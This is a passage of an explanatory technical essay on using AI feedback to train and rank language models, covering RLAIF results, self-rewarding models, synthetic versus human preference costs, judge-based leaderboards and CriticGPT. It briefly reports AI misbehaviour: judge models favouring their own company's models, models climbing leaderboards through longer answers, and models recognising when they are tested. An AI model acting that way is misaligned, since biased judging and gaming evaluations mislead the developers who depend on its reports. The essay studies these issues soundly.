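$$-\,q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad d=r(A)-r(B)$$

where q is the soft label. Say the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.3, which implies a 77% chance that A wins. A rater's vote for A would push the scores further apart. The soft label pulls them closer together, because 77% is more confident than 64%. If this were the only pair, training would settle at a difference of log(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. One soft label therefore also contains information about how close the contest was, which a single human vote doesn't.

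With the best prompts, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with agreement of 73–77% between people, but the 78% covers only pairs where the original rater was highly confident, while the human figure covers the whole dataset, including harder pairs. Asking for an explanation added one or two percentage points to the basic prompt's agreement. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77% to 70%. The size of the labelling model mattered more than these prompt changes, with the smaller PaLM 2 XS agreeing with people on only 63% of summary pairs.

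The labelling model can also score answers directly instead of comparing pairs. In direct scoring, it rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 10% to a rating of 6, 30% to 7, 40% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score is 7.7. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, that becomes a reward of about 0.49. Direct scoring needs no reward model, so it avoids the problem of a reward model becoming unreliable as the policy's writing changes. But the labelling model has to read every answer the policy produces in training, which is expensive if the labelling model is large.

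### What "comparable" rests on

Lee's team trained two reward models from PaLM 2 XS, one on each set of labels, and used them to train two policies from the same model. People then ranked the two policies' answers alongside those of a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
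| Model labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Model labels preferred to human labels, adjusted for length | 47% | 50% |

For harmlessness, people judged each answer separately. They rated as harmless 88% of answers from the policy trained on model labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels, and 64% from the baseline.

This is good evidence that model labels can stand in for human ones on short summaries and everyday chat. "Comparable" means that the differences in the first two tasks were not statistically significant. The evaluation covered about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each, so it could have missed a gap of a few points. All of the policies were small models. Raters also preferred longer summaries, and adjusting for length cut both methods' win rates over the baseline on summaries by 12 points, to 59% and 61%, removing more than half of their lead.

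Reward models trained on human labels predicted people's choices on held-out pairs more accurately than those trained on AI labels: 79% against 74% for summaries, 76% against 68% for helpfulness, and 72% against 70% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues point out that this accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of the final policy. In another of their experiments, people preferred the policy trained with a reward model that was 74% accurate to one trained with a reward model that was 78% accurate.

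The harmlessness result and Constitutional AI both favor model labels, but they aren't independent evidence because both teams used the same human harmlessness labels. Those labels came from Anthropic's early crowdwork, where raters picked the worse reply, a method Anthropic later advised against. The two studies show that a model can beat that set of labels, but they are weaker evidence about how well raters could do with better instructions.

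### Is the gain from the labels or from a stronger model?

A strong model can also write answers for a weaker one to imitate, which is simpler than judging the weaker model's attempts. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. (This is Archit Sharma, not the Sharma of the sycophancy study.) They had noticed that many open projects took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. An improvement after the second step might therefore come mostly from bringing in GPT-4 rather than from training on preferences.

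They trained a range of open models on the same prompts in three ways:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers;
- imitating GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%;
- imitating GPT-4's answers.

Training on GPT-4's preferences improved every model that had first learned from GPT-3.5's demonstrations, often by more than ten percentage points. But training only on GPT-4's own demonstrations did as well or better every time. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. The test should have favoured the preference method, since the same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers.

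One likely reason is that a label can reward only an answer that has already been produced. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. Even with 500,000 perfectly labelled pairs of its own answers, the student ends up worse than if it had copied the teacher, because too few of its samples are as good as the teacher's.

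This criticism is convincing for the open projects it examined, whose gains were weaker evidence for AI feedback than they seemed. It doesn't explain Lee's tie between human and model labels, because both policies started from the same baseline and learned from the same pairs. Two other results from Lee's team count against it as a general explanation. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summary pairs for a policy of its own size, people still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the policy reached a 66% win rate with direct scoring by the model it started from, so it had no stronger model to copy.

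Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a model uses more computation to compare two answers than to write one, since it has to read both. Imitation also requires a better model, which the developer of the best model doesn't have.

### Models that label their own answers

Developers without a stronger model can have the policy judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues argued that human preferences may limit a model to roughly human performance, and that an ordinary reward model can't improve while the policy trains. They had one model write several answers to a prompt and score them, then formed preference pairs from the scores and trained the model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. They repeated the process with the updated model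 as both writer and judge.

After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B had become better at both answering and judging. It beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, but AlpacaEval uses a judge model to choose the winners, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer its answers.

The obvious danger is that a model which believes something false will write it and then approve of it. *Anyprefer* (2025) warns that this can amplify a model's existing biases, because the judge and the policy share the same weights. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it:

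$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%. If it is trained with the penalised objective from the first section, with β set to 1 and the previous round's model as the reference, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Canberra rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. A model that started at 60% for Sydney would become just as confident in the wrong answer. The process makes the model more consistent, which helps when its most likely answer is usually right. That may explain the paper's finding that this simple reward has sometimes outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

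Later methods try to bring in information that the policy lacks or give it an easier judging task. *Anyprefer* gives the judge external tools. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes the reward from a second model's token probabilities, without having it generate a judgment. Developers using any of these methods still need some outside check on whether the answers have improved, since the model's own scores would rise either way.

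### The same money spent on people or models

Most studies compare human and model labels on equal numbers of pairs, although model labels are much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries for about $0.06, including judging the pair in both orders and generating an explanation, against $0.67 for a person. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of one from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at less than $0.01. At that price, a model could judge all 1.4 million comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2 for about $14,000 or less. Lambert estimates that Meta spent $8 million on them.

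Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal budgets. They assumed that each human pair cost $1.30, based on an earlier crowdwork project. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and answers for the synthetic pairs, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order. Each synthetic pair cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. Nearly all of this was for judging ($1,053 of the $1,068 for the whole helpfulness dataset), which fits Sharma's point that models write answers more cheaply than they compare them.

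For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The researchers trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and had another model judge the results. Most of the improvement from synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. At budgets up to $1,000, no human dataset did better than the synthetic one. HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human labels still did worse at $13,000. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate was 59% with that much human data and 72% with the best synthetic data.

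The summarisation result probably understates the value of human labels. The human-labelled pairs came from Stiennon's project, so their answers date from 2020 or earlier. A much newer model wrote the answers in the synthetic pairs. The researchers fine-tuned each policy on the preferred answers before using the preferences, so a policy trained on human data first learned to imitate old summaries. Sharma's team identified the same problem, that a difference in who wrote the answers can look like a difference in who labelled them. The final judge was also a model, although on a sample of 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

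Human preference data can also be poor. One of the datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Lee and colleagues had also tried this dataset and got no meaningful improvement from either human or model labels after adjusting for length. Reddit users vote for jokes as well as helpful answers, and for comments that many people happen to see. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that buyers should check how people produced a set of preferences before treating it as a gold standard.

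### Noise, bias and the data that laboratories guard

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model preferences is that human preferences are noisier but less biased. Human data is harder to collect and filter, but gives a reliable signal once a team has done that work. Model data is easier to start with, but can have unintended effects that are hard to spot because the same bias affects the whole dataset.

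The experiments support the claim about noise. In Banerjee's project, a single vote by the judge matched its own majority verdict 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. A model's agreement with itself is not the same measure as agreement between two people, but a model can clearly apply its standard very consistently.

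Labels can be consistent and still apply the wrong standard. If each label costs a hundredth as much, a company can buy a hundred times as many for the same money, which cuts random error to about a tenth but leaves any shared bias unchanged. The Constitutional AI model's stock reassurances are an example of what a reward built partly on model labels can produce. Calling human raters "low bias" is also generous, since they reward a confident tone and sometimes agreement with the user. The rule is most useful as advice to check human labels for carelessness and disagreement, and to check a policy trained on model labels for repeated habits.

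In published work, models now do much of the labelling. Lambert says in his 2026 lecture that AI feedback "became the default" after early arguments about whether it worked, and he advises newcomers to try it first. He says this depended on models reaching roughly the level of GPT-4, because earlier models such as GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to supervise data. He thinks synthetic data has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, but he calls the picture for preferences mixed. Developers' technical reports show that they still use human labels. NVIDIA, for example, has trained several of its Nemotron models on both human preferences from Scale AI and feedback from language models.

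Several developers have also adopted a kind of training in which a model's judgement does not take the form of a preference at all. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher model assesses every token of it. The signal for each token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The student learns from its own answers, so training corrects the mistakes it makes, which copying the teacher's finished answers wouldn't do. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation. The teacher can be a specialist version of the developer's own model, or the same model with a hint. The coding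 company Cursor used hints to train Composer 2.5. A judge model looked for common bugs in the model's work and inserted advice, and training then taught the model to do what it would have done with the advice.

Even so, Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. This is an observation about an industry that publishes little, and he says no study has worked out the right balance between human and model labels for different kinds of task. Human data may give developers finer control over a model's personality or its behaviour in a product, but he knows of no research that has tested this. In *Lecture 7* he suggests that much of the advantage may instead come from the prompts people write and the feedback users volunteer. If so, a laboratory could have a model do all the labelling and still need people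 to write the prompts.

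## How are models compared with one another when a model is the judge?

Most of the preference pairs in the last section contained two answers from the same model, but a judge model can also compare answers from different models. Developers turn the winning and losing answers into training pairs, and they count the wins to rank the models. A judge that gets many single pairs wrong can still rank models well, because a ranking averages hundreds or thousands of verdicts, but each training label depends on only one.

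### Training pairs from a pool of models

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset that Lambert credits with starting the wide use of direct preference optimisation. Its 63,967 prompts came from public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for every score. The pool deliberately included strong and weak models from the same family. Models in a family write in a similar style, so that style appears in both good and bad answers, and a reward model is less likely to mistake it for quality.

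Suppose four answers have average scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.5. Pairing each answer with every lower-scoring one gives six pairs. Six pairs per prompt would make 383,802 in total, but UltraFeedback has 340,025, presumably because answers with equal scores don't form a pair. A developer can also keep only the best and worst answers. That pair has the safest label, since GPT-4 would have to be off by two points to get the order wrong, but this method leaves out pairs with similar scores. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, Lambert and colleagues pair the best answer with one picked at random from the other three.

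Three students checked GPT-4's judgement on 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three test sets. They could declare a tie, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time.

Cui's team also trained reward models on UltraFeedback with and without added human preference data. The human data raised average accuracy at predicting people's choices from 66.8% to 71.0% across four human datasets. Three of those datasets came from the same projects as the added data. On the fourth, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%, so the human labels helped mainly with predicting other labels from the same projects.

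The Tülu team found that the choice of judge mattered little. They had five models label answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the policies trained on these labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on a set of benchmarks. A model trained on 383,000 UltraFeedback pairs did about as well as one trained on 64,000 pairs covering the same prompts, but adding new prompts improved results. This fits Lambert's suggestion that much of the value of human data lies in the prompts.

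### Why the policy's own answers help

An answer is "on-policy" if the model being trained wrote it. Tülu's starting mixture had 96,911 pairs in which both answers came from other models and 19,444 in which one was on-policy. Including on-policy answers improved average benchmark results compared with using only other models' answers.

A label has the most effect when it discourages something the policy often writes. Suppose that, for some prompt, the policy gives a good answer 30% of the time, a flawed one 69% of the time, and a strange one typical of some other model 1% of the time. If training halves the weight of the strange answer and the probabilities then rescale to 100%, the good answer rises only to 30.2%. Halving the weight of the flawed answer instead raises it to 45.8%. Pairs from other models can still be useful, because real training also affects similar answers.

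Lambert cites a theory that quantifies a similar advantage in on-policy distillation. Doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the accumulated error of a student that learned only from its teacher's text, but only doubles the error of one that learned from its own attempts. He treats this as an analogy for language models, because the theory is based on whether actions are right or wrong instead of on differences in probability.

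Pairing the policy's answer with one from a stronger model also gets around the problem in Sharma's toy example, where the student's own attempts included too few good answers to learn from. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Arena Learning*, built a whole training method on such contests. Their 7-billion-parameter model, WizardLM-β, competed against three other models, two of them much larger. Llama 3 70B scored the answers from 1 to 10, judging each pair in both orders. Each round had three stages, with fresh contests before each:

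1. Where WizardLM-β lost, it learned to imitate the winner's answer.
2. The new version competed again, and the winning and losing answers became pairs for direct preference optimisation.
3. A third set of contests supplied pairs for a reward model, which then trained the policy with PPO.

Selecting the prompts on which the model lost helped by itself. A model trained to imitate the winners on 10,000 of these prompts reached a rating (explained below) of 1,108 on the team's own test, compared with 1,079 after training on the full set of 30,000 and 1,072 after training on a random 10,000. Over three full rounds, the rating rose by 343 points, then 32, then 28.

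The first gain was large partly because the model had started with only 10,000 training conversations. Much of the gain probably came from imitating better models. The same judge picked the training data and scored the final test, which would inflate the result. But the model's average on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which need no judge, also rose from 57.8 to 68.1.

### From verdicts to ratings

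To rank models, a judge compares their answers to a shared set of prompts. A model's win rate is its number of wins, plus half its ties, divided by the number of comparisons. Ratings put all the win rates on one scale, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that connects a reward model's scores to raters' choices. By convention, leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess, where a win rate of p corresponds to a rating difference of

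$$R_A-R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose model A beats model B on 60 prompts out of 100, and B beats model C on 60 out of 100. Each result corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If C's rating is fixed at 1,000, B's is 1,070 and A's is 1,141. The formula then predicts how often A should beat C:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-141/400}} \approx 0.69$$

If A beats C on about 69 prompts out of 100, one rating per model is enough to describe all three contests. Real results never fit exactly, so the software chooses the ratings that make the observed results most likely. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Under its judge model, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

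### When no single score fits

Some results can't be turned into a ranking at all. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for letters and a third for trivia, and the judge orders the three models like this:

| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C |
| Letters | B | C | A |
| Trivia | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on code and trivia, B beats C on code and letters, and C beats A on letters and trivia. The winner of each pairing takes 67% of the comparisons. No single score per model can reproduce these results, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Each model wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing.

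A leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed baseline would hide the problem. With B as the baseline, A wins 67% of its comparisons and C wins 33%, so the order is A, B, C. The order changes to B, C, A with C as the baseline, and to C, A, B with A as the baseline.

In this example the judge is consistent on every prompt and the cycle appears only in the totals, but judges also produce cycles on single prompts. Xu and colleagues tested trios of models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and found cycles on 4–8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 21–23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer judges aren't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions.

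Position bias causes some of these cycles, but Xu's team also found them on prompts where GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts didn't depend on the order of the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds patterns in every model tested that random noise around one ranking can't explain. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't learn such patterns. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) argues that labels that form cycles are often unreliable and proposes filtering them out, though this also risks removing labels that reflect real trade-offs between qualities.

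The effect is milder for whole models. Among 20 models, Xu's team found no cycles in the overall win rates after averaging results over both answer orders. But only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which model was the baseline. Comparing every pair of models removes this dependence, but it takes 190 pairings instead of 19.

### The length correction and the early rankings

Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so a model can climb a leaderboard by writing more. AlpacaEval's correction, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2024, fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form:

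$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{difference in quality} + c\times\text{difference in length}$$

The fit can estimate c because the same model writes longer answers than the baseline on some prompts and shorter ones on others. The correction then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model wins 65% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.62, and its extra length accounts for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of 55%. The method doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also penalize answers that are longer for a good reason.

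Tülu's developers adjusted for answer length during training. In direct preference optimisation, an answer's implied reward is a sum over its tokens. If the policy has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token answer totals 1 and a 400-token answer totals 4. Dividing by the number of tokens gives both answers 0.01, and this version worked best in the team's tests.

Researchers usually check a judge-based ranking by comparing it with the ranking from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench, which like Chatbot Arena dates from 2023, has a judge score answers to 80 two-part questions. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts and compares each model with a fixed baseline. Luo's team made their own test, WizardArena, with 2,000 prompts. The figures below are Spearman correlations, where 100% means an identical order and 0% means no relation.

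| Judge-based ranking | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% | Luo and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 81% | Xu and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | 90% | Luo and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 95% | Xu and colleagues |
| WizardArena | 99% | Luo and colleagues |

The two teams compared different sets of models, so small differences between the rows mean little. The length correction clearly helped, though some of the improvement was to be expected, because Xu's team compared AlpacaEval with a version of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that had already removed the effect of style from people's votes. By their figures, AlpacaEval ordered 35 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Arena before the correction and 17 after it. Comparing every model with every other one reduced this to 13.

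Two arenas' scores can also correlate highly even when the gaps between models differ in size. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o was 257 points ahead of an early Mistral 7B model, which implies that it would win 81% of the time. On WizardArena the gap was 501 points, which implies 95%. The harder prompts may explain some of the difference, but the gap would also widen if judge models picked the stronger model more consistently than people do.

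A judge can give a similar overall win rate to people's and still disagree with them on some kinds of task. In a check of 266 pairs, Cui and colleagues found that their model's average win rate was 67% according to GPT-4 and 64% according to people. On one of the three test sets, though, its win rate was 61% according to GPT-4 and 46% according to people.

### Good rankings from modest agreement

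A judge can rank two models correctly even if it agrees with people about individual answers little more often than chance. Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y on 60% of prompts, and the judge also picks X on 60% of prompts, but independently of the voters' choices. It matches a given vote with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Over 400 prompts, though, it will almost certainly pick X more than half the time, and so rank the models correctly.

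Such a judge would be nearly useless for training when both answers came from the same policy, though it could still make the policy write more like X in general. So a high correlation with a human leaderboard is weak evidence that a model's preference labels are good.

The newest measurements of both kinds of agreement come from *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), in which five judges re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine models, seeing the two answers in both orders. Agreement on single votes was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing as the formula in the second section does, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The nine models form 36 pairs, and the table shows how many of these each judge ordered differently from the voters. Of the 33 pairs that met directly, 23 had a statistically clear favourite among the voters.

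| Judge | Agreement on single votes (kappa) | Pairs ordered differently, of 36 | Clear human results reproduced, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7 |

The low kappas make the judges look slightly worse than they are. The sample left out votes for a tie, but the judges could still declare one, and every tie counted as a disagreement. Each label is also one visitor's opinion, which other readers might not share. The cheaper Haiku agreed more closely with Arena's voters than the larger Claude models did, but its verdicts aren't necessarily more correct.

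A model judge needs few comparisons when its preferences match the voters'. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' favourite with 25 verdicts per pair of models in 22 of the 23 pairs, while it took 50 or more human votes in eight of them. More verdicts don't help when the judge's preferences differ from the voters'. Luna failed to settle on the voters' favourite in 16 pairs, with up to 100 verdicts each.

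A developer without human votes can't easily tell which kind of judge it has. The usual advice is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim found that adding a second judge removed most of Luna's mistakes but left only eight of the 23 comparisons with a result. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't help, because both got the same comparison wrong. Even a large panel can disagree with the person who asked the question. Han and Kim cite Arena's own analysis of 1,460 contests from 2026, which found that when all twelve judge models picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

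### What Arena's customers buy

Chatbot Arena is now a company called Arena, whose business is human comparisons. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that it reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026, eight months after launching a paid service called AI Evaluations. That figure scales recent revenue up to a full year, but customers pay for what they use, so the total for the year could be quite different. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

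Arena's voters are users of a free website, so its revenue doesn't show that companies are hiring more paid raters. Customers get an analysis of how their models do with these users. Sacra, an investment research site, says laboratories can test unreleased versions on users' real prompts. Customers can also trace results to individual test examples, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

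A judge model can compare the same answers for much less money, but it doesn't supply new prompts and can only guess what the person asking wanted. Judge models also tend to favour their own company's models, so an outside verdict is useful to a buyer choosing between suppliers. Arena also argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once models recognise that they are being tested, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

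Arena also uses a model as a judge. AutoEval, introduced in July 2026, uses a reward model trained on millions of human votes to give new models a provisional rating while votes come in. Arena reports that AutoEval predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the newest. If that advantage holds, human votes are useful even for building an automatic judge.

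Collecting votes doesn't guarantee a business. Yupp, a rival of Arena, also offered free access to models and sold the resulting evaluations. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but closed in March 2026 because it couldn't find enough demand. Arena's customers may be paying as much for its well-known leaderboard as for the votes.

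## How do written critiques and rubrics turn a model's judgement into a reward?

The judge models in the last section mostly returned a winner or a score. A model can also write what is wrong with an answer, or mark it against a list of criteria. Researchers first used written critiques to help human raters judge answers, and later turned model-written judgements directly into rewards.

### Critiques for human raters

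In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as its setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

To test whether critiques help, the researchers asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and showed some of them up to eight critiques from the model. On model-written summaries, raters who saw critiques found a flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for those who didn't, and gave a lower average score (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

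To check whether those raters had simply accepted whatever the model suggested, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and still only 45% of the time with it. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so help did not make raters noticeably less careful. But raters with help listed more criticisms overall, including more invalid ones.

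### Learning from planted bugs

Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model, using much the same RLHF procedure as for ChatGPT. Raters find it hard to compare two critiques of ordinary code, because they may not know whether the code has a bug at all. The researchers therefore had contractors plant the bugs:

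1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention.
4. The rankings train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

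A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also to include an invented one. In its last step, CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest reward score plus a bonus for each comment. The size of the bonus controls the trade-off. Suppose a critique with three comments scores 1.2 and one with six comments scores 0.9. A bonus of 0.05 per comment gives totals of 1.35 and 1.20, so the shorter critique wins. A bonus of 0.2 gives 1.8 and 2.1, so the longer one wins. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

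For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT reviewed the same code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors, who weren't told who wrote each critique, preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63% of the time on natural errors and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

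Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own and much more complete than those of unaided contractors. They reported fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than unaided contractors. They mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so their contribution was largely to filter out false alarms. According to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's news report *CriticGPT*, raters with the critic assessed code better than those without it 60% of the time.

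The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers this sharply only 6% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first case, but it clearly helped people find mistakes that the first rater had missed.

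McAleese and colleagues did not test whether labels made with a critic's help produce a better model, because that would have required running the full RLHF process twice. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own.

### Later critics and their readers

Some of OpenAI's later critiques go to working programmers instead of raters. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an automatic code reviewer, built because AI now produces more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, reports that the reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. It does much better when it can read the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, but these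 reactions don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz says a new risk is that developers will rely on the reviewer too much.

In other recent methods, as in Constitutional AI, the critique goes to another model or back to the one that wrote the answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains only the critic, whose comments a fixed answering model uses to revise its work. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticise a stronger one, which then revises its answer. The method keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. Without the relevance check, it would keep a vague comment whenever the strong model happened to correct itself. Checking that the revised answer is correct requires questions with known answers.

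In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a judge model reads the exchange before assigning a reward.

Current models are unreliable at finding flaws in research plans. *Tampered ML* (2026) shows frontier models two versions of a plan for a machine-learning experiment, identical except for one planted flaw, and asks which is sounder. The models miss many of the flaws, and their choice depends partly on which plan comes first. They also favour detailed plans that follow common practice, even when those details contain the flaw. According to the paper, these results are an optimistic estimate of how well models find flaws in practice, because a real plan does not come with a corrected copy for comparison.

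### Judges that reason before they score

A conventional reward model cannot write out any reasoning before it gives a score. This is a disadvantage in mathematics, where a judge may have to redo part of the problem to find a mistake. Developers can instead have a language model write out its reasoning and then score the response directly.

They can also train the judge itself by reinforcement learning. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, call their version RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and their judge was the much larger Qwen3-32B. Training had two stages:

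1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of hard problems, and a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect. From 18,774 of these examples, the judge learned to reason its way to a verdict, earning a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.
2. The trained judge scored the policy's answers to 3,000 other problems, and its scores trained the policy. The judge did not see the correct answers to these problems.

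The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training with different sources of reward.

| Source of the reward | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best of three conventional reward models (7B parameters) | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 35.7 |
| The policy's starting model (1.7B), reasoning first | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning first | 41.3 |
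| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training as a judge | 43.4 |

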